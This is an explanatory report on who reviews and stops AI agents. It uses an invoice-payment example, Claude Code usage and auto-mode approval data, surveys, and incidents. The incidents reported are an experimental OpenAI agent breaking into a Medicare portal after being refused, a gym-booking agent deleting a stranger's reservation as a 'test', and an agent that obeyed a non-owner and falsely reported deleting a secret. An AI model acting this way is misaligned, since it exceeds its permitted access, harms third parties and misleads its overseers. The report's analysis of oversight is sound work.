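Planted cases are the most direct way to check whether an owner is still paying attention. Software would add a fake problem invoice to her queue and block the payment if she approved it. One fake invoice every working day would take more than three hours a month. If she caught 16 of 20, her true catch rate would probably be between 56% and 94%, so the company would need several months of results before drawing conclusions about her. Reid and colleagues also suggest reusing past cases. Someone with plenty of time works out the right answer, and the company compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

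Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of testing is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to pass the test. If every planted case involves a changed bank account, the manager will check those carefully and skim the disputes. Using the results to decide when she needs a break, more training or fewer cases is safer than using them to set her pay.

Even without experimental evidence, it makes sense to separate the owner from anyone who gains by approval, such as a manager with a bonus for capturing discounts. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, such as the number of cases cleared in an hour. In a small firm, the person who gains may be the only one who knows the supplier. Someone else could then review her approvals afterwards, although that won't recover money already paid.

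### Fewer decisions, better prepared

The objections to an exception-only role are strongest when the alternative is a careful review of every case, which the invoice company can't afford. In eight hours, one person reviewing 2,000 invoices has about 14 seconds for each, while an escalation owner with 49 cases has nearly ten minutes, enough to read the file and often to call the supplier. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend setting limits within which an agent may act alone, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need judgement.

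In the MASAI trial, AI support reduced the screen-reading workload by 44% and raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds did not become more common. Clinicians remained responsible for the final decision, so the trial did not test whether software could settle routine cases alone.

A trial of software for detecting diabetic eye disease comes closer to that arrangement. The trial included 900 people, and the software, working without a specialist's review, identified 87.2% of those with the disease. If specialists saw only the people it flagged, they would not see about one in eight of those with the disease, however good their judgement was.

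The same arithmetic applies to the invoices. If the agent refers nine of the ten that need a person and the owner decides 90% of those correctly, together they handle about eight of the ten properly. A reviewer with 14 seconds per invoice would have to catch 81% of the problems to do as well, which seems unlikely. But in tests by Trinh and colleagues, the better models asked about only around half of the gaps in their instructions. If the invoice agent also referred only half of its boundary cases, the hurried reviewer would need to catch just 45%, and more practice or rest for the escalation owner could not make up for the cases the agent failed to refer.

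## Usage data and surveys on who stops agents and who answers for them

People who use coding agents approve almost every action the agent asks about, and many stop reviewing individual actions as they gain experience. In surveys, business leaders disagree about who should answer for an AI system's serious mistake. Both findings bear only indirectly on escalation owners, because the usage data come mostly from people supervising their own coding agent and the surveys record what respondents say about their organisations.

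### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed usage data, drawn from millions of interactions. Some come from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest come from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. The researchers could examine single tool calls in the API data but could not link them into sessions. To protect privacy, they had a Claude model classify the conversations rather than read them themselves, and they checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

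At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was a very heavy user and may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

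The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. Whether they interrupt too rarely depends on how many of those turns went wrong, which the study did not measure.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it, by more than two to one according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Laboratory tests with planted gaps can check for this, unlike a count of questions.

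Most of the agent's stops would not belong with an escalation owner:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Who would deal with it at the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The escalation owner, if the choice depends on company policy |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Usually IT staff |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Whoever made the request |
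| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | IT staff |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | An approver, or the escalation owner if the case is unusual |

A company that sent all of these to one person would fill her queue with missing passwords.

### Why an escalation owner is in a different position

A developer who uses Claude Code sets the task herself, so she knows what she wants. She can watch the agent, run the program to see whether it works, and usually restore an earlier version of a file. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, which requires following the work. In another study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

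The accounts-payable manager has none of these advantages. She receives a file about a payment that someone else's order started, and she can't test a bank transfer before sending it. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, and that the shift from approving to monitoring may be slower or take another form where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

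The API data cover more kinds of work, but software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls and finance for no more than a few percent. People had some involvement in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the more complex ones. These figures are upper limits because the classifying model sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible, but nearly everything the invoice agent does with money would be irreversible.

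Anthropic argues from these results that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Many users do abandon step-by-step approval when they can, but the data don't show that the work is equally safe afterwards. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need fewer approvals. Canada's preference for confirming changes of state is therefore still defensible for payments, provided someone has time to review them.

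### What a 97% approval rate means

The widely quoted figure that users accept 93% of permission prompts comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives no sample, period or method. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%, again without describing the calculation. The two figures may not be comparable, so they don't show that users became less careful.

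Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. Anthropic argues that many users nevertheless approve requests by reflex, and part of its evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. Plans probably get more attention, but they also give people more to disagree with. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, whereas few people have a preference about a command that lists files. An escalation owner's cases should resemble plans more than permission prompts, since the cases are fewer and each involves a real choice.

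To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a project they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. (Approving it had no effect.) The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

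Requiring the testers' approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught only six commands that auto mode let through. They approved 800 of the 937 that auto mode blocked. If a company sent blocked actions to people who reviewed them as these testers did, most of those actions would go ahead. The experiment did not test whether reviewers look harder when they know that software stopped an action, but they presumably would, which is a good reason to state the cause of the hold at the top of a case file.

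Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the fatigue that Turan assumed in simulations. However, Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. None of the testers was working on their own project, and the company was making the case for its own feature. Anthropic had earlier found that the automatic check missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real use, and it advised against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems.

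Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. An organisation that relies on approval should therefore control that setting centrally, because otherwise the people slowed down by the prompts can turn them off.

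New Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have run in auto mode by default since 14 August. When the software blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval. This is closer to referring only exceptions to a person than to having a person approve every step, but a count of blocks is a poor trigger for an invoice agent, which may make a single suspicious payment in a day. If no user is connected when the limit is reached, Claude Code ends the process, so nobody decides whether the blocked action should go ahead.

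### What oversight costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running an agent on a customer-service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, make up 20% to 25%. The estimate is for this kind of work in general, not for a particular bank, and McKinsey gives no sample or method. The estimate excludes fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent, so oversight's share of the total cost is lower.

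McKinsey's other figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of a review. In one example, an agent that signs up 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers adds about $5,000, or $2 per additional customer. McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of such runs. If oversight is again 70% to 75% of the variable cost, each review costs roughly $7 to $15, which pays for five to ten minutes of an expert's time at $90 an hour.

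If these proportions are right, companies have a strong incentive to refer fewer cases. Halving the number of reviews would cut variable costs by more than a third, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by only about 11%. McKinsey therefore advises companies to redesign workflows to reduce exceptions. But a manager can achieve the same saving by loosening a rule. The saving appears in that month's costs, while the fraud that the looser rule lets through may not appear for months.

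People also request fewer reviews when they have to pay for them. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) describes an experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, in which managers looked for planted errors in documents. In the control group, 98% asked for an additional review when it was free and 45% when it carried a cost. The experiment tested referrals by people rather than agents, but people also set the thresholds at which agents refer work. If the invoice company charged each department for the escalation owner's time, it might get fewer referrals even if the number of problems stayed the same.

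Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks need evidence of where human intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay. A company can easily total the cost of oversight from timesheets, but the value depends on what would have happened in each case without it. To estimate that value, the company has to record what the escalation owner changed and what loss this probably prevented.

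### Why a falling escalation rate is ambiguous

An agent's escalation rate can fall because the agent has improved or because its triggers have stopped detecting problems. Prove AI, which develops AI auditing tools, explains that the second can happen when the transactions change but the rules stay the same. For example, a company using the agent acquires a business whose suppliers write their invoices differently, or new accounting software alters the format of a field. A rule that used to match a suspicious invoice then misses it, and fewer cases reach the owner.

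Take again the agent that refers nine of the day's ten real problems along with 40 false alarms. Three later situations would all look like progress to a manager who saw only the total:

| | Cases referred per day | Real problems among them | Share that are real | Real problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 49 | 9 | 18% | 1 |
| Better agent | 29 | 9 | 31% | 1 |
| Weaker trigger | 29 | 5 | 17% | 5 |
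| Weaker trigger with few false alarms | 15 | 5 | 33% | 5 |

The share of referred cases that are real problems distinguishes the better agent from the first weaker trigger, and the company can calculate it from the owner's decisions at no extra cost. But this share is misleading in the last row. The queue there is short and a third of its cases are real, but half the day's problems go through without being referred, and the owner can't tell this from the queue.

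The company has to sample invoices that the agent paid without referring them, and Prove AI recommends that an experienced person review these as if the agent had escalated them. The better agent misses about one problem in every 2,000 unreferred invoices, and either weaker trigger misses about five. In a sample of 2,000, the company could therefore treat three or more problems as a sign of a weaker trigger. That test would give a false alarm about 8% of the time and overlook a weaker trigger about 12% of the time. Reviewing the sample would take 67 hours at two minutes per invoice, and far longer if the reviewer calls suppliers.

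Targeted samples require fewer checks. After an acquisition, the company could check only invoices from the new suppliers. If 100 of those arrive each day and include four of the five missed problems, checking one day's worth would reveal the fault. The company would still need a smaller random sample of everything else, because it can target only the changes it knows about.

As Prove AI points out, such checks are hard to justify in a budget because they take the time of the most experienced staff, redo finished work and usually find nothing. Managers may prefer to rely on the number of errors that surface later, but that number can stay flat for months because nobody has discovered the errors yet. Prove AI cites a KPMG survey of just over 1,000 senior finance leaders, only 29% of whom formally track where their AI adoption fails.

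Among Anthropic employees, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Anthropic found that the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period. That makes a better agent the more likely explanation for the fall, although a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded.

### Who should answer for a serious mistake

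In October 2026, researchers at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania published a survey of more than 1,000 business leaders, ranging from managers to owners. Business Today's *AI budgets are rising, but costs are becoming a bigger problem* credits it to Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective, a consultancy. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports how respondents assigned responsibility for a consequential error:

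- about a quarter chose the employee who used the AI
- another quarter chose that employee's manager
- a similar share chose the company's risk team
- around 10% chose the AI vendor, and about as many were unsure.

Press accounts differ on the exact wording of the question. Entrepreneur refers to an employee using an agent, while *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a question about a chatbot. The difference matters because an employee who copies a chatbot's wrong answer into a letter has had a chance to check it, but she may not have had one if an agent sent the letter by itself.

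The split is also less alarming if it only reflects differences in how companies organise themselves. A bank may sensibly make its risk team responsible, while a small design firm gives that responsibility to the employee. The danger is disagreement within one company, where the employee, her manager and the risk team each expect one of the others to deal with the suspect payment. A survey with one respondent per company can't detect that. More worryingly, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh, when Jeremy Korst, a partner at GBK Collective and a co-author of the report, asked senior leaders who was responsible, they most often said they had never thought about it.

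None of the answers in these accounts was a person the company had designated in advance and given the power to stop the action.

Fortune (2026) reports similar uncertainty in another survey, of corporate leaders, by Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises on executive pay and leadership. In it, 32% said the top executives as a group were accountable for AI strategy, 27% said individual business leaders, 22% said the level below the top executives, and 17% said the heads of functions such as finance. The question was about strategy, so the answers show at most who might appoint an escalation owner.

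Asana, which sells work-management software, came closer to asking about escalation owners in its 2025 survey of 2,025 knowledge workers in the US and the UK. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that a third of them had no idea whom to contact when an AI-related issue arose. The issue could have been as minor as a forgotten password or as serious as a suspicious payment, but an employee who doesn't know whom to contact can't get either resolved. Publishing the names of an owner and a deputy for each agent would take almost no effort.

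### What companies say happens when an agent oversteps

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit organisation for computer security, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January. Token Security, which sells security software for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Of the respondents, 38% said that an action outside an agent's scope requires human approval, 24% said that it must be logged, and 11% said that their organisation blocks it automatically. The published summary does not account for the remaining 27%.

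The 11% figure understates how many of these organisations stop an agent that oversteps. An action that requires approval presumably waits until somebody gives it, so about half of the respondents described a control that should hold the action. Logging alone would not hold it. Human approval is the closest of the three to an escalation owner, but the answer doesn't show whether the case goes to a named person with authority over it or to a shared inbox.

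Survey estimates of how common referral by exception is depend on the answer options. In the Wharton survey, 48% of managers said that AI may do work but a person must approve it before it takes effect, 35% used AI only for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it operate autonomously with monitoring or sample checks. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% chose a mixed option, in which agents act alone on low-risk tasks and a person reviews riskier actions. Another 24% had a person in the loop for most tasks, and 13% reported full autonomy. A company with an escalation owner might have picked the mixed option in this survey and either approval or autonomy in the Wharton survey, which had no mixed option. The mixed option could also describe a company with a fixed list of actions that need approval and no provision for unusual cases.

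Respondents may also not know what their agents do. In the survey of 418 professionals, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, yet in the past year 82% had discovered agents they did not know about. Better monitoring may explain some of these discoveries, but the figures suggest that confidence is a poor measure of knowledge. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's, so they could hardly count reliably how often an agent had overstepped.

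Estimates of how common incidents are also vary. The survey for Token Security found that 65% of organisations had had an incident related to an AI agent in the past year. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which the security company Zenity commissioned, found that 47% had had a security incident involving an agent. Different respondents and definitions could explain the gap. Both sponsors sell protection against such incidents, so they have a reason to prefer broad definitions.

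These self-reports are least reliable about approval. A manager who says that a person approves each action may be accurately describing company policy, even if that person approves 97% of requests and would miss most of the dangerous ones. The invoice company could learn more by checking its own records of the last 100 payments the agent held to see who decided each one, how long the payment waited, and what the person looked at before releasing it.

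## Incidents in which the referral failed or came late

Published accounts of single incidents give more detail than surveys, which count incidents but rarely describe them. To help locate the failure in each incident, we can ask whether anything triggered an escalation, whether the case reached a designated person, whether that person could stop the agent, and how long the process took. No account of the five cases below shows a designated person making a decision before the agent acted.

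| Case | Trigger | Designated person | Power to stop the agent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | None at the time; a later review found the activity | None at the time | OpenAI had it but did not know there was anything to stop | 84 days until the portal's operator read about it |
| Gym waiting list | None before the agent acted | The user, afterwards | Yes, but nobody could undo the action | Not reported |
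| False refund messages | None reported | None reported | Not reported | Under six hours |
| Device at 85% off | None reported | None reported | Not reported | Three hours |
| Mail account (staged study) | The agent asked for confirmation | The agent asked somebody else | The owner had it but did not know | The owner learned afterwards |

### An agent on a Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays the company's statement, the agent struggled to find the figures, then gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services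 Australia and opened internal files.

OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor".

The portal had first refused some of the agent's requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described these refusals as blocks that told the agent "no". Software outside the agent can count refusals, so OpenAI could have automatically paused any run in which an agent kept trying to reach something a website had denied it, whether or not the agent doubted itself.

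OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged a team for urgent human review, but this is the company's own assessment, made now that it knows what to look for. Paging a team also doesn't stop an agent unless the software holds the run until somebody answers. OpenAI's later review covered billions of runs, and if one run in a million triggered an alert, the team would be paged 1,000 times for every billion runs. OpenAI has also blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives the agents stored copies of web pages instead, which protects outside websites even when no trigger fires.

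Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives these times, all in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens non-public files | 19 June, 4–5 a.m. (18 June in UTC) | |
| OpenAI's security team documents the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
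| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | About 29 days |
| Cybersecurity staff find the email | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Almost 36 hours |
| Staff confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 days |
| The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | About 19 September | About 4 days |

The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew about the breach. The company found it only because it was reviewing old runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. For four weeks, OpenAI then knew about the breach while Services Australia, which could fix the portal, did not. An escalation pathway normally ends inside the organisation that runs the agent, but here the people who most needed the information were outside it.

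OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He called its response "not good enough" and said it is better to inform people even with partial information.

OpenAI's account was still inaccurate after four weeks. In its email of 10 September, the company reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but its public statement on 28 September listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. A two-line warning in August would have been less complete, but Services Australia could have started checking the portal a month earlier.

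OpenAI also sent its email to an address for security reports from the public. Staff checked that inbox in a "daily sweep", which is often enough for outside tips but too slow for a company reporting its own agent's actions. According to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, a Turkish report based on The Guardian's coverage, Kwon said OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly. The invoice company could avoid the same mistake by giving its escalation owner, in advance, direct phone numbers for its bank's fraud team and its own main suppliers.

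The agent's run had ended in June, so by September it was too late to stop it. Services Australia could only repair the portal and find out what the agent had taken. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic both say they would welcome. Anthropic told the inquiry it would notify the authorities within days. A 72-hour deadline starting when OpenAI discovered the incident would have cut about 26 days from the 84 that passed before Services Australia read the email, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the incident.

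Finding missed cases afterwards is also expensive. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. Information Age reports that the company has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents.

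### A question that became an action

An agent used to book gym classes reported to a person only after it had acted. On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published a notice about the case, which ABC News had reported the day before. A man named Andrew had booked classes using OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents. He was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent removed the person in first place and could not put that person back.

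Andrew had only asked whether the move was possible, but the agent removed somebody else to make it. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's message, which described the removal as a test and told Andrew he was now third. The agent could have told Andrew that the move would mean removing somebody else, and then waited.

Nothing in the published messages suggests that the agent was in doubt before it acted, so it would be better to trigger referral on any change to a record that belongs to someone other than the user. The software should apply this rule whatever the agent calls the action, since even a "test" removal from a live waiting list removes a real person. The invoice agent needs the same rule, so that it can't "test" a supplier's new account by sending money to it.

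International Business Times UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the agent had already told Andrew it had booked classes further ahead than the gym's rules permitted, so he could have stopped it then. But he was experimenting with the program and stood to gain from moving up the queue, so he was poorly placed to decide whether the agent should continue. The gym should have decided what happened to its own waiting list, but the agent had no way to ask the gym.

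Andrew later had the agent write to the gym's software supplier about the flaw. International Business Times UK found nothing to suggest that anyone told the displaced member what had happened. A person who receives a case after the fact can still help, for example by contacting whoever lost out, but only if they know who that is.

ASD's notice recommends having a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may affect other users, and refers readers to the joint cyber guidance of May. Approving one change to a stranger's booking would take a few seconds, though having to approve every search for a gym class would defeat the purpose of the agent.

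The evidence for this case is thin. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, which led some readers of Schneier's post to doubt the story. Accounts also differ. In the text Schneier quotes, the agent books several weeks ahead, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports months. International Business Times UK reports that Andrew took first place in the queue, not third. ASD attributes the facts to ABC News and doesn't mention an investigation of its own, so its notice adds official advice but no independent confirmation.

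### Mistakes in the instructions

Ordinary business errors can spread just as quickly. Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, described two examples to Bloomberg, and Entrepreneur repeats them. Both are anecdotes from an interested party, since Teramind profits when employers worry about such mistakes, and neither account names the business involved.

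In the first incident, an employee of a large American retailer used AI to automate emails to customers. The instructions contained a mistake, and in less than six hours the system wrongly notified over 18,000 customers of refunds or cancellations. Thousands of them contacted customer service. In the second, a marketing employee at an electronics company used AI to set and publish prices. Because of a mistake in the prompt, one of the company's main products was on sale at 85% off for three hours. More than 700 customers ordered it, and the customer-service team spent weeks dealing with the consequences.

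If the accounts are accurate, the systems probably did roughly what their faulty instructions specified. An agent that follows a bad instruction correctly may have no reason to report low confidence, so the company needs a referral trigger based on the size or number of the actions, whoever caused them.

The retailer's system sent at least 50 messages a minute. A limit of 100 cancellation messages, with the rest held for a person to review, would have stopped it within about two minutes. With an alert but no hold, the system would have sent at least another 1,500 messages if the escalation owner had taken half an hour to read the alert.

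The electronics company could have held any price cut of more than, say, 30% for review before customers saw it. Even the employee who wrote the faulty prompt would probably have recognised an 85% discount as a mistake. She would be less likely to catch a subtler error, such as a discount of 12% instead of 10%, because she might assume the prompt was right, so it would be better to ask somebody who hadn't written it.

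Entrepreneur's account leaves out who noticed either mistake and whether that person had the power to stop the system. The six hours could have gone to discovering the problem or to finding someone with access to the off-switch. A company would need to know which, because better monitoring would shorten only the first delay.

### Asking the wrong person for permission

An agent can also stop and get a clear answer but still do damage because it asked the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which 20 AI researchers tried to make agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts and could run commands on their own virtual machines. Each had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. The agents handled routine email alone and could refer unusual or suspicious messages to their owners through a chat service.

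One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. When Natalie kept pressing, Ash suggested resetting its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, then approved again when Ash asked her to confirm, and Ash carried out the reset.

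Chris learned of this afterwards and had to reinstall the mail software by hand. The reset had not worked, because the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, but the agent claimed that it had deleted the secret. An owner who relied on its report would have believed that the password was gone along with the mail setup.

In this case the agent had a trigger for referral, since it recognised the reset as drastic and paused twice. But it treated Natalie as having authority because she was the one talking to it, and the question never reached the owner, who would lose the mail setup. More generally, Shapira and colleagues found that the agents complied with most requests from non-owners unless a request looked overtly suspicious. One agent disclosed 124 email records in response to such a request.

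The remedy is to take the choice of recipient away from the agent. Software can store the name of the escalation owner for each kind of action and send that person every confirmation request, whoever started the conversation. Otherwise, the invoice agent could recognise a change of bank details as risky and still ask the fraudster to confirm it.

Shapira and colleagues also noticed that their agents readily asked their human operators for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. An agent that asks frequent questions may therefore still fail to ask its owner before a destructive step. The study shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is, because it did not try to estimate failure rates, its early setup had frequent technical faults, and its participants were looking for weaknesses.

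### Who answers to the customer

A company has difficulty shifting responsibility to its own system when that system misinforms a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking his flight, and the airline refused the refund. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its website.

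In *AI Safety for Business*, an opinion article in International Business Times Australia, the lawyer and AI entrepreneur Sean Callagy relates the decision to an older legal principle that whoever acts through another is responsible for what the other does. Callagy also notes that the ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and applies only to the parties. The chatbot also gave information rather than taking actions through tools, so the case does not settle every dispute about an agent.

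An escalation owner would have helped Moffatt only if some mechanism had sent them his question. The chatbot answered an ordinary question wrongly, and checking its answers against the airline's written policy might have caught the error. Once he complained, a person with authority to honour the chatbot's promise could have ended the dispute before it reached a tribunal.

The decision makes the company responsible to the customer but doesn't determine who inside the company is responsible, which is what managers disagreed about in the Wharton survey. In the retailer's case, about a quarter of them might have blamed the employee who wrote the faulty instructions. But somebody else had presumably allowed one employee's instructions to reach 18,000 customers without a limit or a second check.

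Criminal law may leave nobody responsible. International Business Times UK describes three Australian offences that could cover conduct like the gym agent's, but all three require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew had asked a question and learned of the removal afterwards. The article reports no charges.

### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that blame falls on whoever was nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, the human operators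 took much of the blame, although the design of the automation had made their task harder.

An escalation owner could easily be treated this way. Her name is in the register, and few people outside the company will know that she saw only 49 of that day's 2,000 invoices. If €18,400 goes to a fraudster, it is simpler to say that the responsible manager failed to stop it than to explain that a rule about new bank accounts was missing.

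Leaving the role unnamed would avoid this, but then nobody would decide on the suspect payment. It is better to name an owner and give them the authority, resources and right to stop the agent. Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make told ITPro that an AI workflow without a named owner should not be running, and ITPro adds that the owner must be able to change or suspend it. Donna Wilczek of Basware warned in the same article that employees with a long queue and little explanation will click through it and then take the blame for decisions the system had effectively made. Both work for vendors, but their advice has some credibility because it makes the role more demanding for their customers.

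How much the owner should answer for depends on what reached her. Suppose the fraudulent payment went through in one of three ways:

- The agent never referred it. She made no decision, and the accountable owner should explain why no trigger covered recently changed accounts.
- The agent referred it because of a disputed discount, and the case file omitted the change of account. She decided the question in front of her, and whoever designed the file shares responsibility for the loss.
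- The file showed the change and the supplier's old telephone number, she had time to call, and she released the payment without calling. That decision is hers.

Time pressure can move a case from the third group towards the second. If she had 100 cases that day and had told the accountable owner that she could handle 49, the company chose to accept hurried decisions. It should therefore record her warning and its response. It also needs to put the limits of her authority and workload in writing before the agent starts work.

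The manager also has to be able to stop the agent without being punished if her suspicion proves wrong. A mistaken halt to the payment run may delay payment to several hundred suppliers by a day, but if the company reprimands her for it, she has in practice lost the right to stop the agent. The company can still reasonably ask whether the evidence justified the halt and whether stopping a single supplier's payments would have been enough.

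If an owner uses these conditions to blame a mistake on the file, the queue or a missing rule, the company can check her claim against its records. Any responsibility that she doesn't bear falls to the accountable owner. Blaming her for a case she never saw would leave the missing trigger in place, so the next fraudulent payment could go through the same way.

### Incidents nobody hears about

Public incidents cannot show how often escalation works, because a payment that an escalation owner stops rarely makes the news. In the earlier example, the agent refers nine of the day's ten real problems and the owner decides 90% of those correctly. Over 250 working days, they would settle about 2,025 problems properly and fail on about 475. A newspaper might report one of the 475 failures, but it would have little reason to report any of the other problems.

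Some failures also stay hidden. The Medicare breach might have remained unknown without OpenAI's email, and a company that overpays a supplier may never notice. The number of published incidents therefore can't show whether the failure rate is high or low. A rise in that number could reflect more agents, better detection or more interest from journalists.

The five cases are also weak evidence about escalation owners. An owner with excellent judgement would have changed nothing on the Medicare portal, because no case reached anyone while the agent was running. A limit on messages could have stopped most of the retailer's false emails before anyone made a judgement. The cases are stronger evidence for triggers that don't depend on the agent, and for software that holds an action until somebody answers, than for any claim about how well a designated person decides.

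Australia's proposed reporting rules could supply some of the missing information if they covered more than failures. A company that reports an incident could also state how many cases its agents referred to people in the same period, how many of those were real problems, and how many the recipients stopped in time.
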